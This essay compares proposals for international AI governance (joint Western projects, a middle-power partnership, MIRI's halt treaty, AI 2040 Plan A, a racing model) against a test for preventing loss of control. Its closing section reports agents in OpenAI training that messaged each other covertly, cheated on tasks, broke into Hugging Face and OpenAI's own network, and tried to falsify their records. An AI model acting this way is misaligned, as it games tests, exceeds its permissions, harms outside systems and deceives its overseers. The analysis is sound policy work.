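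The draft treaty is weaker than the plan it is meant to put into law. It requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the rule about founders, so the June proposal would pass. It is also unclear about how to count non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares, and the reserved 10% also carried no votes, only the founders' 67% would count. The United States would then have 78% of the votes and could make every major decision alone.

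The treaty also does not define deployment. If it covers only release to customers, the project could use the June model for its own AI research while the four allies still blocked its release. Blocking release would then be a poor safeguard against a model suspected of tampering with records.

The allies could get more influence over training through the project's responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. The policy needs two thirds of the votes to pass, so the allies and a group of other countries with about 19% of the votes could refuse to approve it until it included an automatic pause for cases like the one in March. They would also need a rule about who decides when the conditions for a pause have been met.

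Allies could also hold a technical veto. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests that chips could require cryptographic approval from several parties before starting a large training run. His main aim is to make smuggled chips useless, but in a joint project the requirement would give allies control over training, which MacAskill's voting rules do not. It would also let any one of them stop the work for reasons unrelated to safety.

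### Protection against a single government

The main argument for sharing control is about political power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. If the project's systems obeyed its governing board, the board might gain enough power over other countries to become, in effect, a world government. In a purely American project, a president with authoritarian ambitions might be able to keep that power permanently. If several governments shared control, the others could resist.

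MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a single leader chosen at random. But the American president, with 52% of the votes, would decide all ordinary questions, including who runs the project from day to day, whatever the median leader wanted. Protection against a president who wanted to be a dictator would have to come from the supermajority rules and, if the president ignored them, from the switches and divided keys.

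Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy because the United States would be easier to persuade and because public support for authoritarian rule is lower in the likely member countries. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely members. The nine founders would still exclude more than seven billion people from the most important votes. MacAskill calls this unjust but thinks such a coalition may be the only feasible way to give other countries any meaningful control.

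Sharing control also creates risks. More governments would mean more bureaucracy, which MacAskill fears could let competitors catch up or even lead to an AI takeover through incompetence. Spies would also have more places to steal from. Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, although several Americans spied on it too. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security. MacAskill would spread them out so that the United States could not seize them all, but this would leave more sites to protect from spies.

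Belfield doubts that Washington would grant allies votes. He models his own proposal, a partnership between governments and companies, on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the costs, and the United States would make the decisions after informing or consulting them. They could complain or leave, but not overrule it. MacAskill's design meets one of Belfield's objections, since the United States could never be outvoted. But other members could still block its decisions on deployment, and an American president might find that equally unacceptable.

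Allies would therefore have to bargain for their votes. MacAskill suggests they form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did with Intelsat. The allies could offer money, researchers and guaranteed chip supplies, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He admits many of the threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

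### One Western project or several?

Even a well-designed joint project would remove its Western competitors. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were very uncertain whether this would be an improvement, but their best guess was that centralising development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

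Several projects can check one another, because rival laboratories have the expertise to expose misconduct and a reason to look for it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. With a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to find a secret loyalty built into a model. Hadshar and Davidson also asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. MacAskill's switches and keys are meant to prevent this, but a government might be able to disable the switches or copy the weights while the model was running.

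The case for a single project is that companies would no longer race each other, and the West could pool its computing power to get further ahead of China. Hadshar and Davidson expected only a modest benefit from ending the race between companies, because regulation could also restrain them and they sometimes compete to look safer. The larger lead over China might not last if China responded by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model weights. And if governments had created the project to beat China, pausing could be politically harder even with a larger lead.

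Their conclusion depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledged that a higher risk could justify centralising. MacAskill has moved closer to their position and become more hesitant about an international project, because he now thinks that an intelligence explosion may be milder than he once expected and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

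Hadshar and Davidson also mention a compromise in which several companies continue to build AI but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. For loss of control, this has an advantage over both extremes because the body approving the model would not be building it.

MacAskill later proposed something similar for companies outside the joint project. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he would limit the project's monopoly to very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and the project could audit them throughout training or place supervisors on their staff. He does not propose that an outside body audit the project in the same way, although the project would be building the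 most dangerous systems.

### Rivals and the four-part test

Under MacAskill's plan, members would exclude states that were not in good standing, potentially including China and Russia, from AI trade and try to stop other countries from supplying them with chips. But the plan offers China more than most coalition proposals do. China could buy equity and become a voting member, though not a founder. If it stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it could still share in the profits and receive a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Belfield's plan is more clearly aimed at staying ahead of China, and he considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

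On the four-part test, Intelsat for AGI does best on its mandate. The draft treaty defines safe models partly as those the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control. But this duty belongs to the whole organisation, which must also build AGI, attract investors and stay ahead of competitors. As in Aschenbrenner's project, preventing loss of control is nobody's main job.

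The project would own enormous computing power, but MacAskill reserves none of it for safety research and provides no separate safety staff. As owners, the founders should be able to learn what the contractor is doing. Belfield expects partners in a joint project to share at least the timing, length, computing power and data of each training run. This would be useful but would not show whether a model was misbehaving, and MacAskill's treaty has no provision for stationing the allies' own examiners in the laboratory.

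The project can certainly stop its own work. The weakness is that the United States controls the vote on training, while its allies have only a veto over deployment and the emergency switches. A safety office with its own computers and the power to suspend training would do more to prevent loss of control than giving the allies a few more percentage points of the vote.

### A project without the United States or China

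Other researchers want mid-sized economies to build advanced AI without either superpower. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, and 28 others made this case in a November 2025 memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). They call the potential members "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The memo does not list members, but its examples are mostly from Europe and the wider G7.

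The partnership would pool these resources to train general-purpose models at or near the frontier. It would have a few core research centres and use computers in several countries. Members would train the models together and share the costs and the right to use the results. Each country could then run the models for its own companies and public services.

In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues expected five new European "gigafactories" to add at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. They also hoped to attract researchers back, noting that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who have built their careers in America and may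 not want to leave.

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an American export-control order in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode strengthened the case for independence, because it showed the kind of dependence that the Blueprint warned about. But the plan now looks harder to carry out. The European Commission did not open its tender for the gigafactories until the end of July, so the 2027 target looks doubtful.

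Brookings argues for a more modest effort focused on industrial AI and robotics in areas such as hospitals, power grids and railways. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. A full frontier project would still depend on American chips.

The Blueprint seeks independence from both superpowers and treats American as well as Chinese control of AI as a danger to the partnership's members. Ben Harack, a co-author, described the partnership as a potential "third voice" between the two powers in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, cites a scientific consortium with American members as evidence that such cooperation need not be hostile to the leading powers. The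 partnership would still strengthen its members' armed forces and add another competitor in frontier AI.

The proposal combines safety work with capability work. Abecassis and colleagues treat responsible development as a goal of the whole partnership, a way to recruit researchers and a commercial advantage, since hospitals and governments want AI they can rely on. Some of the research would be on new methods of making advanced AI trustworthy, which could produce safer models than adding safeguards at the end. But the same leaders would be responsible for catching up with the Americans and for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to keep training.

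The Blueprint does not fully meet any of the four conditions. It creates no body with loss of control in its mandate and sets aside no staff or computing power for the problem. Members would have better access to a model they owned than to one built in California, but the Blueprint does not specify who would examine the model during training or who could stop the work. It leaves the details of governance to the founders, while recommending quick decisions and considerable freedom for the partnership's managers. The founders could still add a safety body with the power to halt training, and would have a good opportunity to do so before any country had invested billions in the first model.

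Even if they succeeded, the most capable models would probably remain American for some time. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) therefore urged Canada and the European Union to jointly demand information about unreleased frontier models. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that other experts favour a coalition of middle powers that would set safety rules, partly because they doubt that Washington is acting in good faith on safety. Either approach would cost far less than building a rival model, but both would need some way to make American companies cooperate.

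## The case for including the rival

Most of these coalitions would keep China out, at least at first. The case for including it starts from the risk of loss of control. If nobody knows how to control AGI, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and every other country shares the danger.

### A race that both sides lose

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made this argument in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*, the essay whose subtitle is *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He was answering Amodei's first version of the entente, in which the coalition would gain its advantage partly by "scaling quickly". His argument has four premises:

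1. A coalition that wants a clear lead has to race to build AGI.
2. If the coalition races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. At that pace, someone will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that suit humanity.
4. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including its builder's.

Tegmark concludes that the competition is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. It differs from an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

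The argument depends most on its third premise, that AGI will come before the means of controlling it. This could be true even if AGI does not come soon. Tegmark points out that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged. AI companies also spend much less on control than on making their models more capable. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not accept that a company might be keeping one secret, because it would want the winner to have the plan if it lost the race. This is persuasive about a complete solution, but a company could still have commercial reasons to hide a partial one.

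The strength of the argument depends on how likely a race is to end in loss of control. Suppose a government puts that chance at 20% and thinks democracies have a 70% chance of winning if control holds. Racing then carries a 56% chance of a democratic victory, a 24% chance of a Chinese one and a 20% chance of disaster for everyone. If the chance of losing control is instead 90%, the chances of victory fall to 7% and 3%, and it hardly matters who is ahead. Tegmark is closer to the second estimate. But even at 20%, a government has good reason to prefer a deal that avoids the race, as long as it expects the deal to hold. At moderate odds, the dispute is therefore largely about verification and enforcement.

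Tegmark proposes instead that every country push ahead with "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. National regulators would approve it much as they approve drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. They would not approve AGI until its developers could quantify its safety, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. For AGI that might be uncontrollable, the standards would cover development as well as release, so they could apply before a model had a chance to escape from a laboratory.

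He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to harmonise them and press other countries to follow. This avoids having to negotiate a treaty first. But a country that restrains its own laboratories is still exposed to foreign ones, and national standards give it no way to check those laboratories. Regulators would also need a reliable test of whether an advanced system can be controlled, and nobody has one yet.

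### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that deals with verification. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They believe even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two powers paused.

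The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anthropic's proposed rules begin at ten times the treaty's limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit.

To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster would take to train a model. Running efficiently, it performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so it would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster of that size could do a small training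 run but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

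A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China would do much of it. Before any training run in the middle range, the body's staff would examine the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The two countries would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and their intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips.

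The technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The Executive Council above it would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Either government could prevent a run from starting, because its inspector could refuse to approve it. Once an American run was under way, however, the draft's wording appears to let Washington veto an order to pause it. China could refuse to approve the next run, but the first model might be finished by then. The ban on the largest runs is more secure, since neither country could raise the limit over the other's objection.

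The draft says much less about who would make AI controllable. The technical body has divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and restricting research, but none for alignment. Yet one suggested condition for ending the halt is that alignment researchers have a record of success over several years. Universities and companies would presumably do this work, but the research ban might cover some of it, because a training method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. The technical body's director could create an alignment division, and the body could allow larger runs for safety evaluations.

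### Alliances between enemies

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such terms by comparing the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These partners did not have to like or trust each other to cooperate, because they shared a worse enemy.

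MIRI prefers this comparison to the usual one with nuclear nonproliferation. The nuclear powers kept their own weapons while trying to stop others from getting them, whereas this treaty would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The comparison also suggests how much governments will spend when they feel threatened. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost.

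But those allies could see their attacker. The danger from Germany was already clear to many people in 1939, yet Stalin signed a pact with Hitler that year. Britain and the Soviet Union came together only when German troops invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Churchill offered help that day. A superintelligence might not leave its victims time to form an alliance after its first attack.

MIRI concedes that critics could call the threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer, and that people can imagine a data centre full of AI geniuses as a hostile foreign country. But an American or Chinese company would have built that "country", and the company's government would hope to command it, whereas neither Churchill nor Stalin could have hoped to command the German army. Wartime allies have often been tempted to make a separate peace, but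 a government that broke this treaty might hope to dominate the world.

Wartime allies could also see one another fighting, whereas a country complies with a halt by not doing something. Its partners need inspectors in its data centres to check, which is more openness than the Western Allies and the Soviet Union ever required of each other. And if the halt succeeded, nobody would see the danger it had prevented. Leaders who took office 20 years later would have to keep making sacrifices to prevent something that had never happened.

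The break-in at Hugging Face made the danger a little more visible, but governments could treat it as one company's security failure.

### Plan A: a slower race in several countries

In July 2026 another group, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan that would include China without freezing AI at its present level. *AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and the American government in it is unusually wise. Fictional candidates for president in 2028 also debate alternatives. One of these, Plan B, is to fight China with a US-led coalition, according to SmarterX.

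Development continues partly because the deal might not last. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives two precedents in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the partners should get what they need from a slowdown within a decade or two.

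Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train models in these data centres. Both countries would cap the models' capabilities at the same level and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and they could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

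In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that each country would regulate its own companies. Foreign auditors would check the data centres, and the public could follow the research. Companies would have to disclose "everything but the model weights", as he put it in Axios' *First look*, including how they trained and aligned their models. Outside scientists could then find mistakes, and companies in other countries could catch up. Helping them catch up is one of the plan's aims, because it would stop any single company or government from gaining too much power.

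Under Plan A, companies would do the early safety research, and outsiders would check and build on it. Later, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would do most of the research inside guarded data centres. The centres' network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. MIRI's treaty has nothing comparable. But Scher and colleagues had already warned that early AGI systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. Plan A addresses part of this objection by allowing many years for the work instead of a few months.

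The plan's procedure for stopping dangerous work is much less developed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes a dispute from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it because a model could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and yelling on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The critique objects that there is no agreed way to settle such disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even this arrangement would be much better than the status quo.

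If bargaining failed, each country could destroy the other's newer data centres. Each might control the other's kill switches, or the data centres might be built abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The threat of sabotage, rather than war, is meant to deter either side from returning to a secret race. However, experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A leader might also destroy a rival's chips for reasons unrelated to safety. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that mutual vulnerability would bring stability, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests.

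The two plans do well on different parts of the four-part test:

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Yes. The technical body exists to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence. | Partly. National regulators share the task, with no joint regulator. |
| **Staff, money and computing power** | Partly. It has a budget and staff, but no guaranteed computing power of its own. | Unclear. Alignment research gets many AI workers, but no joint body has its own resources. |
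| **Access during development** | Yes. Examiners see code and data before training and can request copies of the model during it. | Yes. Companies publish their research and foreign auditors inspect the data centres. |
| **Power to stop the work** | Mostly. It can order a pause, subject to an American or Chinese veto. | Within each country. Between countries, it depends on bargaining or destruction. |

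The technical body in MIRI's proposed treaty comes closer to being an institution responsible for loss of control than anything in Amodei's coalition, and it would give a foreign government a say over American training runs. The treaty bans the systems that would be hardest to supervise, so the body would have an easier job than supervisors under Plan A, who would have to oversee increasingly capable systems. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even then.

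### The entente's replies

Advocates of a democratic lead can object that verification may fail. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

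That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would have about one sixty-seventh of the world's original computing power. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would close that gap in less than four years. Plan A is meant to slow this progress, but it also calls for publishing research that a secret project could use. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, which might protect the deal for longer but would require governments to monitor what scientists study.

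Amodei objects that authoritarian countries would keep going during a halt and nobody could stop them. China's government could probably hide a project more easily than the American government could, because it controls the press and can punish whistleblowers more freely. MIRI's treaty relies partly on interviews with researchers but lets their own governments oversee the interviews, so a Chinese scientist might say very little with an official in the room. Large data centres would be easier for inspectors to detect, because they need a lot of electricity and equipment under any political system.

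A government that believed superintelligence would destroy it would also have little reason to cheat. But MIRI imagines one power fairly confident of the danger and the other only worried enough to hesitate. The less convinced government would be more tempted to cheat, and its partner would know this.

Strict verification would also pose a problem for people who want to protect democracy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's monitoring could let governments read almost everything people do with AI, including business plans and political strategy. One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative in the scenario except shutting down AI development, and that the plan could still work if much more AI use were kept private.

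Another reply is that a deal will be easier to get from a position of strength. Amodei expected a strong coalition to isolate its adversaries until they were better off accepting its terms, and Aschenbrenner proposed making China an offer once the United States was clearly going to win. Plan A partly supports this view, since it predicts that China will sign because China is losing and would prefer a tie. But by the same reasoning, an American president who expects to win has less reason to sign.

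The critique also questions whether China would feel desperate enough. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists areas where China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. An author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both governments may therefore be most willing to negotiate when neither is sure of winning.

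A deal from strength would also have different terms from MIRI's treaty and Plan A, which would restrict both sides. Aschenbrenner's offer would limit China's development but not the coalition's, so it could prevent a Chinese accident but not an American one.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. This plan would not require Washington to trust Beijing at the start. But if he is wrong about how much China depends on American progress, the United States would give up part of its lead before getting anything in return.

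### Premises in common

The two sides agree on more than their policies suggest. Both expect that very powerful AI could arrive within years, that it could give its owner a decisive advantage, and that it might escape human control. Both want more time to make it safe, would not rely on a rival's word, and see chips as the best means of enforcement. MIRI's treaty includes export controls, though it would apply them to any country that stayed outside the agreement.

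Scher and colleagues and Amodei may not be far apart on the odds of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and they consider 10% enough to justify a halt. Amodei's main objection is that a halt could not be enforced. The two sides also disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with losing control, and about whether a coalition would use its lead to work on safety. Tegmark has since described a split among people concerned with AI safety, between those who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own side to build it safely, and those who do not want to race at all.

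In 2026 the leading companies became somewhat more open to coordination. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as saying that the world would benefit from having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinating to slow future development where necessary. Neither statement settles whether China should help run such a mechanism, but a slowdown that left out Chinese companies would give them a chance to catch up.

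Both sides could also support research on verification, since a coalition will need to check compliance whether it bargains now or from a position of strength in 2030. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government's AI testing body and industry form a consortium to build and deploy verification technology.

The United States and China can build on the plans for AI safety talks that came out of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will not be enough. The summit will have produced "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further steps.

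## Would a lead over rivals be spent on safety?

Most plans for a democratic coalition treat a lead over China as a safety measure, because developers who are comfortably ahead can slow down when their AI systems show signs of trouble, but developers who are level with a rival have to keep going. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for a six-month delay, Amodei wanted a buffer of a few years, and MacAskill wanted the joint project to be far enough ahead to stop and start when it needed to. If they are right, chip controls and tighter security help prevent loss of control as well as misuse by the Chinese government.

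The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The lead is real, and the people in charge know roughly how long it is.
2. Companies inside the coalition do not use it up by racing each other.
3. Somebody who can stop the work decides to do so, and does it in time.
4. The extra time is long enough to solve the problem.

A mathematical model from 2013 shows how the size of a lead and the number of competitors could affect caution. The events of 2026 give some evidence of how companies and governments respond to a warning.

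### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

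A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at *1 − e*, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on enmity and on Δ, the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up:

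*s = Δ/e*, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking and staying behind. To overtake, it has to cut its safety to just below *s − Δ*, which gives it about that chance of a successful AI. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at *1 − e*, so its expected payoff is *s(1 − e)*. The two options are equally good when *s = Δ/e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking.

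Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese team has 0.7, and enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.2, so the American team chooses a safety of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. The Chinese team could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.05. That is worth the same to it as staying behind, which gives it a 25% chance of an outcome it values at 0.2. If chip controls then reduce the Chinese team's capability to 0.5, the gap doubles and the American team can raise its safety to 0.5.

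| Gap between the teams | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.8 | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

This supports the advocates of a lead, since a larger lead allows more safety. But halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. If a coalition doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by methods that also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its leading team would be no more careful than before.

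Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 37.5% risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and an average risk of about 59% if both capabilities are public. The leader is more careful with public information than with none only if its lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of such races. A coalition that knows it has a huge lead can slow down, but one that knows its lead is small may hurry more than if it had known nothing.

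Adding competitors also increases the danger. A third team, drawn from the same range, raises the risk in the public case from 59% to about 69%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is an argument for a single Western project.

A small extension of the model shows that a large lead over China may not let a company choose complete safety if another company in the coalition is close behind. Suppose the leading American company is 0.8 ahead of its Chinese rival, with enmity of 0.8 between them. It could choose complete safety if China were its only competitor. If another American company is only 0.1 behind, though, and enmity between the two American companies is just 0.2, the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.5 without tempting the other to overtake, and chip controls against China would not raise that limit.

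In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, which leaves out warnings that come partway through and regulators who could respond to them. Each team also acts as one person who knows the risk and cares fully about it, but in a real company, managers may not hear what the engineers have found. There is also no way to convert a gap of 0.4 in the model into months.

The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that an AI lead would be so decisive. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. If AI gives the leader a large advantage but not domination, the rival will keep competing, and the leader may never feel safe enough to slow down.

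### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 the danger came from inside OpenAI, a leading American company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the Hugging Face break-in to reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. The main model involved was an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI trains and tests many agents at once, each a copy of a model working on its own task. It had meant to keep many of them apart and offline. In May, agents found that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused the store to fail, but the leaders who handled the failure did not know about the messages. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase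 the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. The agents began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they found a method that worked for every task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. That search led them into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They gained nothing from it, because the scorer would have accepted the answers they already had.

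Starting on 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion into its own systems.

Two employees of the testing group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in some places, on a small scale. OpenAI's own report adds that some agents declined to join the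 attack.

This is strong evidence about what the agents did, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own network and its planned remedies. It could also redact non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about the report.

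Neither report lists competition with China as a cause. OpenAI points to training that rewarded cheating, tasks that gave agents no safe way to stop, and safeguards it had not applied to internal tests. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

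Running that monitor would have used some computing power and hardly any of America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the concrete regulations safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If so, companies can take many precautions without losing much ground, whether they are ahead or not. OpenAI had not run the monitor even though it worked in the leading country.

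The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping from test environments to cheat. A coalition that keeps these companies ahead therefore can't treat the July incident as bad luck at one firm.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Eight days later, OpenAI said that some work was slowly resuming under new controls, such as stricter isolation and compulsory monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller training runs and gathered more evidence of alignment. The company described significant costs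 and delays to its research.

OpenAI kept releasing models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

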